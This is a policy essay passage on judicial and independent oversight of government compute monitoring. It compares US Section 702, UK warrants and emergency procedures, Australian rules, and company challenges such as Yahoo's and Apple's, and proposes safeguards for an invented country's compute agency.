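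A compute agency might want a thematic warrant for companies that rent chips through a suspected smuggling network. The commissioner might approve it with four companies on the list and find forty on it six months later. If the warrant covered "companies linked to the network", an official rather than the commissioner would have decided what counted as a link. A safer warrant would define the link, for example as a shared owner or bank account, and require fresh approval to go beyond ten companies.

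Bulk interception warrants cover far more people, and most allow searches for every purpose on a government list that IPCO has tried to make more specific. But if an analyst wants to read the collected messages of a particular person in the British Islands, Parliament generally requires the agency to get a separate warrant for that person, signed by a minister and approved by a Judicial Commissioner.

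Class warrants apply to "bulk personal datasets", such as travel records, in which most people are of no interest to the agencies. One warrant can cover every dataset of a described type, including those an agency acquires later. The agency must apply for a separate warrant if a dataset contains health records, or if it raises new or contentious issues that a minister and a commissioner ought to consider. This exception is useful, but the head of the agency decides whether an issue is contentious enough to need a separate warrant.

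Amendments that took effect in October 2024 added two more arrangements, which IPCO now oversees. The first covers datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category of these, the agency can add datasets in that category without asking again. The second covers datasets that another organization keeps and an agency searches remotely.

A warrant to search another organization's dataset is harder to assess, because the agency may not know exactly what the dataset contains. The organization can also change the dataset after the commissioner approves the warrant. Suppose a cloud provider lets officials search its records of customers' names and chips, then adds minute-by-minute power readings to the same database. The officials could now learn what kind of job a customer was running, although nobody had considered whether they should.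 An approval for compute monitoring should therefore list the fields officials may search, and searching a new field should require a new approval.

| Approval | What it covers | What needs separate outside approval |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 certification | A category of intelligence, for up to a year | Generally nothing for each target or search |
| UK thematic warrant | A group, or several people in one investigation | Usually nothing for added names |
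| UK bulk interception warrant | Overseas communications, searched for listed purposes | Reading the messages of a person in the British Islands |
| UK class dataset warrant | Every dataset of a described type | Datasets with health records or contentious issues |
| UK third-party dataset warrant | Searches of a dataset another organization holds | Searches of a dataset the warrant doesn't describe |

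### Reports on 2,000 customers

Judges in the invented country could approve each of the 2,000 customers in the quarterly reports separately. At the pace of Britain's Judicial Commissioners, 2,000 decisions would take about 290 days of judges' time a year, slightly less than four commissioners work in a year. Efficiency is therefore a much weaker reason to approve the whole program at once than it is for Section 702, which has hundreds of thousands of targets.

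The better argument for a single approval is that, with separate ones, the agency would give the same reason 2,000 times, because each customer is in the reports for renting a lot of chips. A judge who accepted that reason for the first customer would have to accept it for the rest, and would soon be approving names without considering each one. It is more useful to ask once, carefully, whether the government should collect these reports at all and what it may do with them. One set of rules would also treat customers alike, while three judges working separately might reach different answers about similar companies.

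A demand for one customer's full file is different because an official has chosen that customer for a reason, such as a suspicious bill, a tip from a rival or a personal grudge. Someone outside the agency can examine that reason, so trained officials should still approve each of the 150 demands a year individually, as proposed earlier, and technical inspections should still go to a judge.

### What a compute certification might contain

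A compute certification could be structured like one under Section 702. Two senior officials, such as the commerce and justice ministers, would sign it each year, and the court would appoint an independent engineer as well as a lawyer to comment on it. The rules below are examples for the invented country.

| Part | Example rule | What the judge would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Customers who rent at least 500 advanced chips at once | Why not 5,000? |
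| Data fields | Name, owners, provider, type and number of chips, dates | Could officials manage with less? |
| Permitted uses | Finding unreported large training runs, and customers whose owners may not rent chips | Could an inspector tell when a use falls outside the list? |
| Sharing | Only with named agencies, for a permitted use, with a written record | Will those agencies follow the same rules? |
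| Retention | Delete entries after two years, unless an open case needs them | How often has an older entry been useful? |
| Searches | A written reason and a log entry each time; outside approval to look up a particular customer | Does the system block a search that lacks them? |

The judge could test the threshold with some arithmetic. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a 90-day quarter perform

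$$500 \times (990 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.3 \times (7.78 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If the agency wants to find training runs of $10^{26}$ operations, a customer of this size would need more than 21 years to complete one. The agency might reply that a developer could split a run among dozens of smaller accounts. That's a reasonable concern, but the judge could ask for evidence that anyone does it, or suggest collecting only the owners' names for smaller customers so that the agency could spot accounts with a common owner.

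The list of permitted uses matters most for preventing drift into new uses. "National security" would be too broad, since officials could use it to justify looking up almost any AI company. The list should also prohibit uses of the reports such as checking on a company bidding for a government contract or helping a domestic firm compete with a foreign one. If the government later wanted to use the reports to investigate cyberattacks, it would have to submit an amended certification. The judge might then decide, as the FISC did about the drug trade, that the old rules were not strict enough for the new purpose.

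A certification could also limit how far the program may grow before the next review. If the reports covered more than 2,200 customers, 10% above the number the judge had considered, the agency would have to return to court and explain why. Under the same 10% limit, Section 702's growth in 2025 would have required the government to return to the FISC.

An American version would need a clear test in the statute, because a judge who applied only the Fourth Amendment might approve almost any collection of cloud bills. The Supreme Court has generally held that people lose most of the amendment's protection for records they leave with a business such as a bank, although in 2018 it made an exception for phone location records. The statute should require the judge to decide whether each data field is necessary for a permitted use and whether that use justifies the intrusion.

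### When an official looks up a company

For most customers, a search of the pooled reports for their name is the first decision anyone makes about them individually. The judge who approved the certification could not have considered that decision.

American legislators have argued for almost two decades about whether the FBI should need a warrant to read Americans' messages collected through surveillance of foreigners. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a separate warrant for information the government had already collected lawfully would be a mistake, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Supporters of a warrant reply that the court never considered the American whose messages the FBI wants to read, because the target was a foreigner.

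For now, a supervisor or lawyer inside the FBI must agree to any search about an American, according to ODNI. The government's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* adds that a lawyer must approve a search about, for example, a religious figure, and that the FBI's deputy director must personally approve some searches about politicians and journalists. A lawyer must also approve a "batch" of searches run together. These rules make agents explain their searches to a colleague, but one who works for the same agency and wants its investigations to succeed.

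Baker's objection has more force for compute reports than for emails, because one quarterly entry reveals much less than a person's messages. An official who looks up a company's latest entry learns who owns the company and how many chips it rents. Two years of entries also show how the company has grown and when it ran its large projects, which is information a competitor would pay for. The agency could reasonably be allowed to check a single entry with only a written reason, such as correcting a provider's mistake, but need outside approval to search several quarters.

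The extra work would be manageable. Suppose 600 of the agency's 3,000 searches a year needed this approval and the rest were narrow checks or general questions, such as how many customers rent more than 10,000 chips. The trained officials who approve demands for customers' files would together have two or three more requests each working day. Their British counterparts handle about 900 a day in total.

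A compute law shouldn't copy the American proposals word for word, though, because they would protect only "US persons". Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, that term includes most companies incorporated in the US. The proposals would therefore protect a French AI company's American subsidiary but not the French company itself, even if it rented American chips. Governments have good reason to look more closely at some foreign owners, but they can do this by listing such scrutiny as a permitted use. The official who approves the search can then check that the company has such an owner.

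Software complicates the rule because it can examine every customer at once without anyone typing a name. More than two dozen advocacy groups warned in November that AI makes it cheaper for the government to analyze people's data on a large scale, according to Common Dreams. If the agency ran a classifier over all 2,000 customers every night, approval for each customer would be meaningless. The judge should approve the classifier as part of the certification, after the engineer has tested it. An official would then need individual approval to open a flagged customer's history. In the earlier example, a 95% accurate classifier flagged 118 customers and was wrong about 99 of them, so it would be unwise to treat a flag alone as sufficient reason.

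The record of individual searches would also help the judge at the yearly renewal. If a third of the 600 approved searches concerned foreign ownership and none of them uncovered a barred owner, the judge could ask why the agency still needed to search for that purpose. If officials kept asking to search for reasons the certification didn't allow, the judge would know where the program was likely to expand next.

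## What happens when there is no time to ask first?

In an emergency, the United States, Britain and Australia all let officials start surveillance before an independent person has approved it. Australian police must apply for approval within 48 hours. In Britain a Judicial Commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day, and US officials seeking an individual order have seven days to apply. If the answer is no, the surveillance stops and the law limits what officials can do with the information. A compute agency's emergency orders would cut off customers' service, and deleting data afterwards would not undo that.

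### Emergency orders in the United States

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example has booked a flight for tonight, and the FBI thinks she will send the copied files to a foreign government before she leaves. The Attorney General could authorize a wiretap immediately.

The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Issuance of order*, requires the Attorney General to reasonably determine that officials need the surveillance before they could get an order, and that the facts would justify an ordinary order. The FBI therefore still needs probable cause to believe that the engineer is a foreign agent. The Attorney General must also tell a FISC judge when authorizing the surveillance, and apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days.

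If no judge has approved the wiretap, it must end when agents have the information they wanted, when a judge denies the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. If it ends without a judge's approval, nobody may use information from the wiretap in a trial, a regulatory hearing or any other official proceeding. Federal officials also may not use information about an American in any other way without that person's consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The statute doesn't require officials to delete anything, and the Attorney General, who authorized the wiretap, is responsible for checking that they obey these limits.

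A different rule applies when a foreigner under lawful surveillance abroad turns up in the US. The agency can continue the surveillance for 72 hours if its head reasonably determines that a gap would put someone at risk of death or serious injury. If no court order follows, the agency generally cannot keep what it collected during those hours.

Section 702 had an emergency procedure for whole programs. The Attorney General and the intelligence director could start collecting under a new certification if they determined that important intelligence might otherwise be lost or arrive too late. They had seven days to file the certification and the court normally had another 30 to rule, so a program could run for 37 days before a ruling, or longer if the court extended its deadline. (The ordinary review in early 2025 took 60 days.) If the judge found a defect, the government had to correct it or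 stop. The law also restricted the use of Americans' information collected under the defective part, though the judge could lift that restriction after the correction. Officials can't start a new program this way unless Congress renews Section 702.

A compute agency would hardly need such a route for its routine reports, because a new type of quarterly report can wait a month for a judge's decision.

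### Urgent warrants in Britain

In Britain, the Home Secretary would issue the warrant for the engineer's messages and then inform a Judicial Commissioner. *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications* of the Investigatory Powers Act allows this whenever the person issuing the warrant considers the need urgent, but it doesn't define "urgent". The government's code of practice gives two main examples. One is an imminent threat to life. The other, a chance to gather intelligence that will soon pass, could describe a great deal of intelligence work.

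The commissioner's deadline is in working days, so holidays extend it. If the Home Secretary issued the warrant on the Thursday before Easter, the commissioner would have until the following Thursday, which is as long as the American limit.

If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the agency must stop as soon as reasonably practicable. The minister cannot ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider the refusal, although this is possible with an ordinary warrant. The commissioner can order the agency to destroy the material or set conditions for keeping and using it. In hacking cases, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also lets the commissioner authorize more hacking if the agency needs it to stop the operation, for example to remove software from a phone.

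The commissioner must consider any arguments from an "affected party" before deciding what happens to the material. The Act uses this term only for the person who issued the warrant and the person it was addressed to, so it does not cover the engineer. Anything the agency did before the refusal remains lawful.

### Australian emergency authorizations

Under the Surveillance Devices Act 2004, a designated senior officer can authorise Australia's federal police to use a surveillance device without a warrant. The main ground is an imminent risk of serious violence or substantial damage to property. The device must be immediately necessary to deal with that risk, and applying for a warrant must be impracticable. Other provisions cover cases such as the likely loss of evidence of certain serious crimes. In 2021 Parliament extended the emergency procedure to data disruption, which lets police alter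 or delete a suspect's data.

Within 48 hours, the police must ask a judge or tribunal member to approve what they did. A reviewer who disagrees can order them to stop, or can issue an ordinary warrant if the surveillance has since become justified. The reviewer can also control how the police handle the information but cannot order its destruction, because someone may need it to investigate whether the police acted improperly.

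ASIO has a separate procedure for intercepting communications. Its head can issue a 48-hour warrant if the Attorney-General has not yet decided on a request and waiting would seriously harm security. The head cannot do this if the Attorney-General has refused the same request in the past three months. The Attorney-General can revoke the warrant, but no judge reviews it.

| Procedure | Who can act first | Deadline | If the reviewer refuses |
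|---|---|---|---|
| US individual order | Attorney General | Apply within 7 days | Limits on use, but no required deletion |
| Section 702 (lapsed) | Attorney General and intelligence director | File within 7 days; ruling normally within 30 more | Correct or stop; limits on Americans' information |
| UK urgent warrant | A minister, or a police chief for some hacking | Ruling by the end of the third working day | Commissioner can order destruction or set conditions |
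| Australian federal police | Designated senior officer | Apply within 48 hours | Reviewer controls use but can't order destruction |
| ASIO interception | Head of ASIO | Warrant ends after 48 hours | No independent reviewer; Attorney-General can revoke |

### How often do officials claim urgency?

IPCO publishes the number of urgent authorizations under several powers. The shares for 2024 are easy to work out.

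| Power | Authorized in 2024 | Urgent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 | 8.6% |
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 | 18.7% |
| Police bugging of homes and cars | 203 | 9 | 4.4% |

Almost one in five hacking warrants took effect before a commissioner had approved it. Commissioners refused nine interception and hacking warrants that year. Even if all nine were urgent, commissioners would have refused only about 1% of urgent warrants. The low rate could mean that ministers and police chiefs judge emergencies well, or that commissioners are reluctant to reject an operation that has already begun.

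Requests for communications data give better evidence that officials exaggerate urgency. The share graded for a decision within six working hours fell from 25% in April 2024 to 18% in November, after IPCO objected to misuse of the grade. Some of the misuse broke the government's code of practice. If the April share had continued, authorities would have marked almost 2,000 more requests as urgent in November. A rise in the next-day grade, from 27.5% to 32.1% of requests, offset most of the decline, so many investigators who had been using the six-hour grade could apparently have waited until the next day.

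An overseer can also take stronger action. In late 2021 IPCO found several errors in how the UK National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping obtained communications data and ordered it to stop approving its own requests. IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* (2024) says the Commissioner gave the power back after an inspection in December 2022.

### Mistakes after hours

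An emergency procedure can also fail because officials handle the paperwork badly. IPCO reports that in 2018 the Home Office forgot to send one urgent warrant to a Judicial Commissioner. Nobody noticed until the agency asked to renew the warrant, which had by then been active for five working days. The agency stopped, and the Home Secretary and a commissioner approved a new application. Urgent warrants normally expire after five working days, which limited the harm, but this one stayed active after the commissioner's three-day deadline passed.

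In autumn 2021 the Home Office reported an error in how it signed urgent warrants outside office hours. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2021* (2023) says the department had been signing them this way for several years. The department changed its arrangements immediately, and the Commissioner asked every agency that intercepts communications to check its own procedures. By March 2024 IPCO was satisfied that the Home Office had fixed the problem.

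IPCO's 2024 summary says that IPCO found the error, but its earlier report and the prime minister's statement in Hansard (2023) indicate that the Home Office did. If the earlier accounts are right, Judicial Commissioners missed the problem through years of reviews. They were probably concentrating on the reasons for each warrant rather than on how the department had signed it.

Governments can also relax the deadline under pressure. In March 2020 the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* (2020) gave commissioners nine working days instead of three to review an urgent warrant, and let urgent warrants last 12 working days instead of five. Commissioners needed the flexibility because of COVID-19, and the change expired after a year. While it was in force, a warrant issued on a Friday could run for almost two weeks without independent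 approval.

### Why a cut-off needs a different remedy

A judge who refuses an emergency demand for records can order the agency to delete its copy and give a sealed one to the overseer, in case someone needs to investigate. Doing so prevents much of the further harm, even if officials remember what they read.

Deleting data does nothing for a customer whose service the agency has cut off. Suppose the customer rents 40,000 chips at an invented price of $2 an hour each. Every day of interruption wastes

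$$40{,}000 \times 24 \times \$2 = \$1.92 \text{ million}$$

in rent. A week's wait for a ruling would waste about $13.4 million. A developer in the middle of a training run can usually resume from a recently saved copy of the model, but a company whose product goes offline may lose its users permanently.

An emergency order should pause the work if possible, and the provider should save the customer's files and hold the chips for the customer. Otherwise the provider might rent the chips to someone else, and the judge would have nothing to restore.

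The law would also need to provide explicitly for compensation. If it copied the British rule that everything done before a refusal remains lawful, the customer might have no grounds to sue the government. If it also copied the American rule that protects companies from lawsuits when they help with emergency surveillance, the customer couldn't sue the provider either. The government should pay the rent for the lost hours whenever the customer has done nothing wrong, and lost profits as well if the agency lacked good grounds.

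Officials might hesitate in a real emergency if they feared their agency would face a large bill. Paying from a central fund would reduce that risk, and publishing the amounts would still give officials a reason to be careful.

### A clock, a definition and a count

The deadline for reviewing a cut-off should be shorter than for a wiretap, and counted in hours rather than business days because data centers operate at weekends. The head of the agency would inform a duty judge at the time of the order. The judge would make a first ruling within 24 hours and hold a hearing with the customer within 72. If either deadline passed without a ruling, service would resume automatically, so that an administrative error could not keep a company offline.

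Officials should be able to act first only if serious harm is likely before they could explain the case to the duty judge by phone, which might take an hour. Serious harm would mean death or injury, major damage to other people's computer systems, or the escape of a dangerous model. The agency would need the same evidence as for an ordinary order and would have to show that a milder step would not work. It could not use this power if it had caused the emergency by waiting.

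Each year the overseer would publish the number of cut-off orders, how many were emergencies, and how many judges upheld, narrowed or refused, along with the hours of service lost and the compensation paid. If a judge refused an order because it was not urgent, then for the next year the agency would need a judge's approval by phone before any cut-off. IPCO did something similar when it suspended the counter-eavesdropping authority's power to approve its own requests.

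### Testing the rules on three orders

The agency in the invented country issues three emergency cut-off orders a year. Suppose the first comes on a Saturday night, when someone is using 500 rented chips to attack hospital computers. Patients could be harmed within the hour, so the agency is allowed to cut off service before calling the judge, and it does. The judge upholds the order on Sunday. At the hearing on Monday night, the customer proves that a criminal had stolen its password. The judge restores service 48 hours after the cut-off, and the government pays $48,000 in rent. It owes nothing for lost profits because the agency had good grounds to act.

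In the second case, the agency's classifier flags a customer for training a large model without reporting it. The run uses 40,000 chips and has 60 days left. Officials have known about the flag for two weeks, so they could easily have asked a judge before stopping the run. In the earlier example, five in six such flags are wrong. The judge refuses the order after 20 hours. If the customer has done nothing wrong, the government owes it $1.6 million in rent, plus lost profits.

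The third customer starts copying a dangerous model to a foreign server. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at two bytes each, a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second could send it in

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2 \times 8}{10^{10}} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 27 minutes. The agency has no time to explain the case to a judge, but it only needs to block transfers out of the data center. The judge restores the customer's other work and keeps the block in place until the hearing.

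The overseer would report one order upheld, one refused and one narrowed. It should also describe each case briefly, because with only three orders, a single refusal moves the refusal rate from zero to 33%. It should ask why the agency handled all three cut-offs that year as emergencies, when it could have taken the second to a judge two weeks earlier.

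## Can the companies that hold the records refuse?

A company that receives a secret order for its customers' data can usually ask a court to cancel it, but few have tried. Yahoo fought American surveillance orders in 2007 and lost. Another US provider won in 2022 and 2023, and Congress then changed the law to cover companies like it. Since early 2025, Apple has been contesting British government orders to open its encrypted backups, and no judge has yet ruled publicly on whether the orders were lawful.

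A cloud customer normally doesn't know when an agency demands its records, so the provider may be the only outsider able to contest the demand in time. The provider may also know something the agency doesn't, such as that the account belongs to a different company with a similar name, or that the demand would also cover the records of forty other customers.

### Challenging a Section 702 directive

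A company had to start helping as soon as it received a Section 702 directive, but it could petition the FISC to change the directive or set it aside. The judge had five days to dismiss a frivolous petition and normally 30 days to decide a serious one, and could cancel the directive only if it was unlawful. If the company refused to help without petitioning, the Attorney General could ask the court to compel it, and a company that disobeyed the court's order could be fined for contempt. Either side could appeal to the Court of Review. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies can still challenge directives that remain in effect after the statute expired, and the government can still enforce them.

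A company can contest the law much more easily than the facts. The government gives it the email addresses or phone numbers to monitor, but not the analyst's reasons for choosing them. If the analyst has confused two people with similar names, the company is unlikely to notice.

### Yahoo's challenge

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702. The act let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence order companies to help monitor people abroad without a court order for each target. Yahoo received its directives that November and refused to comply, so the government asked the FISC to compel it.

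Yahoo argued that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant before the government could read its users' messages, at least when those users were Americans abroad. It added that even if national security justified an exception to that rule, the surveillance would be unreasonable because no judge reviewed the individual targets.

The temporary law expired in February 2008, while the case was pending. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FISC ruled that it could still enforce directives already issued under the law, because a transition clause kept them in force.

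Judge Reggie Walton ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008, and refused to suspend his order while Yahoo appealed. The government proposed a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. After $n$ weeks, Yahoo would have owed

$$\$1.75 \text{ million} \times (2^n - 1),$$

which comes to about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. Yahoo began handing over messages in May, before the Court of Review had heard its appeal.

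The Court of Review ruled against Yahoo in August 2008. It accepted that Yahoo could argue on behalf of its users, because the 2007 law gave companies a right to challenge directives. But it held that the government did not need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believed to be abroad, and that the agencies' internal safeguards made the surveillance reasonable.

The judges also noted that Yahoo had presented no evidence of actual harm or likely abuse. Yahoo probably could not have found any. The government had shown the judges, but not Yahoo's lawyers, its procedures for choosing targets and handling Americans' messages, and Yahoo had no way to learn what the agencies did with the messages.

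The court published an edited version of its opinion in January 2009, without Yahoo's name. Most users did not learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. The government released about 1,500 pages of the case file in September 2014, almost seven years after Yahoo first refused.

### The provider that won

The next important case was about which companies had to help at all. Section 702 covered phone companies, email services, businesses that offered computer storage or processing to the public, and any other "communication service provider" with access to people's communications. A company whose name is still secret received a directive and argued that it fitted none of these descriptions.

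The FISC agreed in 2022, and the Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023. The judges said that Congress could close the gap. The published opinions are so heavily redacted that readers cannot tell what the company does, but the New York Times reported in April 2024 that the dispute concerned a data center for cloud computing.

Congress closed the gap that month. It dropped the word "communication" from the catch-all category, which now covered any service provider with access to equipment that is or might be used to carry or store communications. Almost any server or office router qualifies. Congress excluded hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities such as libraries, but not office landlords or repair firms. In testimony to Congress in January 2026, Goitein said the change let the government demand help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

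The Justice Department promised to apply the wider definition only to the type of company in the court case, but only one administration made that promise, and the text of the law allows broader use. A bill before the current Congress would narrow the definition again, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A cloud provider that rents computing power to the public was probably already covered by the old definition. The amendment matters more for companies further from the customer, such as a landlord that supplies a building, power and cooling for other people's servers, or a contractor that repairs them. They may know little about the customers and have no contract with them, so they have less reason to object than Yahoo did. A chipmaker might have access to a buyer's equipment if it also maintains the machines, but not if it only sells its products.

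Despite all this, the government still couldn't use Section 702 to demand a list of everyone who rented 500 chips, so it had not become a compute-monitoring law.

The unnamed company's victory lasted only about a year, but the case forced the government to ask Congress for a power it had tried to use without Congress's approval. Legislators could publicly debate how far the power should reach, though they could not discuss the company that had prompted the change. A compute law should name precisely the types of company it covers, so that an agency cannot extend it to a landlord or repair firm by sending a letter.

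### Apple and the British notices

Yahoo objected to handing over particular messages, but Apple's dispute with the British government is about the design of its product. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts most of a user's iCloud backup so that even Apple cannot read it. In January 2025 the Home Secretary gave Apple a technical capability notice that reportedly required it to be able to decrypt such backups for users anywhere in the world. As Computer Weekly explains, police and intelligence agencies would still need separate permission for each target before obtaining any data.

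Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a Judicial Commissioner must approve such a notice first. The Home Secretary must consult the company beforehand, but the commissioner works from the Home Secretary's papers. A company that still objects can ask for a review before going to court. A technical board that includes industry representatives then considers cost and feasibility, while a commissioner hears the company's evidence and considers whether the notice is proportionate. The Home Secretary decides, but can confirm the notice only if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves. Section 702 has no equivalent. A similar technical board would be useful in compute cases, because a judge may not know how much work an order involves.

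In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users. It also took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Act bars a company from revealing that it has received such a notice, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*, so Apple could not tell its customers what it was challenging.

The Home Office wanted the tribunal to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. Singh and Johnson (2025), in their April 7 judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, call this "a truly extraordinary step". They had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger to national security unless it was irrational or legally flawed, but they rejected her claim that naming the parties and the subject of the case would do harm. By then newspapers around the world had reported the notice, and President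 Trump had told The Spectator that he had objected to it.

Five members of Congress had asked the tribunal to let them discuss the reported notice with Apple. The judges, Singh and Johnson, replied that the tribunal had no power to allow this and that the Home Secretary would have to decide. Apple therefore could not tell legislators in its own country whether the British government had ordered it to weaken its product.

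Diplomacy led Britain to narrow its notice to Apple before any judge had ruled on it. In August 2025 the US intelligence director announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that British officials then issued a new notice limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October, according to Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group that has brought its own case against the notices. Apple filed a second challenge in July 2026.

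The government still refused to confirm that it had given Apple any notice. On November 19, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that it had in a public judgment. Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide* (2026) reports that the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized briefings to two newspapers about the notice. Authorized briefings make it difficult for a government to argue that a fact must stay secret.

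The hearing shows how a court can divide up a secret case. Everyone attended the public part. Apple stayed for the private part, but Liberty and the other campaign groups had to leave. Neither Apple nor the groups could attend the closed part, where a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued in their interests. Apple therefore missed some of the argument about whether to reveal the notice it had received.

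The tribunal has yet to decide whether to reveal what the notice requires. The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that a hearing on the main case is not expected until 2027, two years after the first notice. A small cloud provider, unlike Apple, probably couldn't wait that long.

### Why few companies fight

The phone companies' behavior before 2013 is a warning against relying on companies to object. From 2006, the FISC ordered them to hand over Americans' call records in bulk, and the law let them challenge those orders. In August 2013, a few months after Snowden's leaks, a FISC judge noted that none of them had ever challenged one. The American Civil Liberties Union, not a phone company, brought the case in which an appeals court ruled against the program.

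Companies have several reasons not to challenge a surveillance directive. US law protects a company from lawsuits if it obeys, and the government pays it for its help. If it refuses, it pays its own lawyers and risks a fine. Because the case is secret, it can't use its refusal to attract customers. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) concludes that companies have "zero incentive" to stop cooperating.

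Some companies also want government contracts and may worry that refusing will lose them, even without proof that the government retaliates. Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the phone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA withheld a contract after Qwest refused to join a surveillance program in 2001. The claim is unproven, and he made it while defending himself against insider-trading charges, of which a jury convicted him.

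Apple had a stronger reason to fight than the phone companies did, because the notice threatened a feature it was selling to customers around the world. The phone records orders did the phone companies little harm as long as they stayed secret. Companies' reasons to fight compute orders would probably differ in the same way. A chipmaker might go to court over an order to build remote shut-off switches into its chips, because foreign buyers would hear of it and look for other suppliers. A cloud provider asked for one customer's bills would lose much less by complying, and might even welcome the demand if the customer were a competitor.

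### Would companies stop cooperating after Section 702 lapsed?

When Section 702 was about to lapse in June 2026, some of its supporters warned that companies would refuse to help. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, predicted "high-stakes litigation" and saw a real possibility that collection would stop for a time, according to States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026). The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement, said the idea that such lawsuits would suspend collection was "nonsense".

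The text of the law supported the skeptics. *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* (Laperruque, 2026) quotes the transition clause that kept existing directives in force. The same rules preserve companies' protection from lawsuits, so a company risked more by refusing than by complying. In *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), Goitein adds that the FISC would have to resolve a challenge within 30 days and that a company would risk penalties of $250,000 a day. That figure comes from the Yahoo case, since the statute leaves the penalty to the judge.

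Opponents of the warning slightly overstated their case. The Brennan Center wrote that the Yahoo case had already "tested and resolved" the effect of a lapse. The FISC ruled on that question, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the Court of Review upheld the result without addressing it. Demand Progress, a campaign group, cites an earlier lapse, in April 2024, that led to no public reports of a gap in collection. But that lapse lasted only a few hours overnight, so companies had little time to consult lawyers.

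Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any risk it could easily avoid.

A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that collection was continuing and that nobody had tested the legal theory in court. In November, the intelligence director testified that collection had not fallen substantially, which suggests that no major company had stopped cooperating. A smaller company may have filed a challenge without the public knowing, since the FISC could keep such a case secret for months. Still, the companies have so far behaved as their incentives would predict.

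### What would a right of challenge need?

In the invented country, 30 cloud providers receive 150 demands for customers' records a year, an average of five each. If providers challenged one demand in 20, judges would hear seven or eight cases a year, which would take about 15 days in total at two days per case. The courts could easily manage this, so the harder task is to create a right to challenge demands that providers would use.

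The law should give the provider standing, the right to bring the case, and let it argue for its customer's interests as well as its own. It should also list grounds that a provider can check, such as whether a demand names the wrong company, asks for data outside the approved fields or lacks the required signature. A provider cannot judge whether the agency's suspicion is reasonable without seeing the evidence.

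To challenge a demand for records, a provider needs a lawyer with security clearance who can read the agency's reasons. The lawyer might not be able to share those reasons with the provider but could dispute them before the judge. Small companies rarely have such a lawyer, so without help only the largest providers would go to court. The overseer could keep a list of cleared lawyers and pay their fees whenever a challenge was reasonable, even if it failed.

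A provider also needs a stay, which suspends the demand until the judge rules. Walton denied Yahoo one. For a compute demand, the provider could seal a copy of the records so that nobody could alter them, and the agency would wait up to ten days for a ruling. Fines would begin only if the provider still refused after losing. In an emergency, the agency could take the records before the ruling, under the safeguards for emergency demands.

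Retaliation is harder to prevent, especially against chip sellers. Yahoo didn't need a license to run an email service, but Nvidia needs one from BIS for many of its exports, and US law largely keeps courts from reviewing BIS's licensing decisions. An official could delay an application for a month without mentioning the company's lawsuit. The law could keep challengers' names from licensing staff and set deadlines for licensing decisions. If BIS refused or delayed a license for a company that had brought a challenge in the past year, the overseer could examine the file.

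These rules would deter obvious retaliation but might miss subtler forms. With only 30 providers, a few of which bring challenges, the overseer could not show statistically that those few waited longer than the rest. Some companies would still decide that good relations with BIS mattered more than a customer's privacy.

### Should customers be able to challenge too?

Providers will often not object, so customers need their own right to challenge demands for records about them. Customers also know facts that the provider doesn't, such as why they rented so many chips in a particular month.

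People who suspect secret surveillance can challenge it more easily in Britain than in the United States. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. The program's secrecy made this almost impossible to prove. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal can hear a case on "assumed facts", which means the judges suppose that the surveillance happened as alleged and decide whether it would be lawful. The government does not have to confirm anything. Computer Weekly reports that before the tribunal confirmed Apple's notice, it had planned to use this method so that lawyers could argue the case in public.

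A compute tribunal could do the same for a customer who suspects that an agency has its file. But most customers would never suspect anything, so the agency should have to tell them afterwards. The notice could arrive six months after the demand or when the investigation ends, whichever is sooner. A judge could postpone it if the agency showed that the customer would destroy evidence or move chips out of reach.

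The customer would then have, say, 60 days to ask a judge to review the demand. The agency would already have read the file by then, but the judge could still order the agency to delete its copies, stop using what it had learned and pay for any harm. An official might also think harder before making a weak demand if the customer would get a letter about it in six months.

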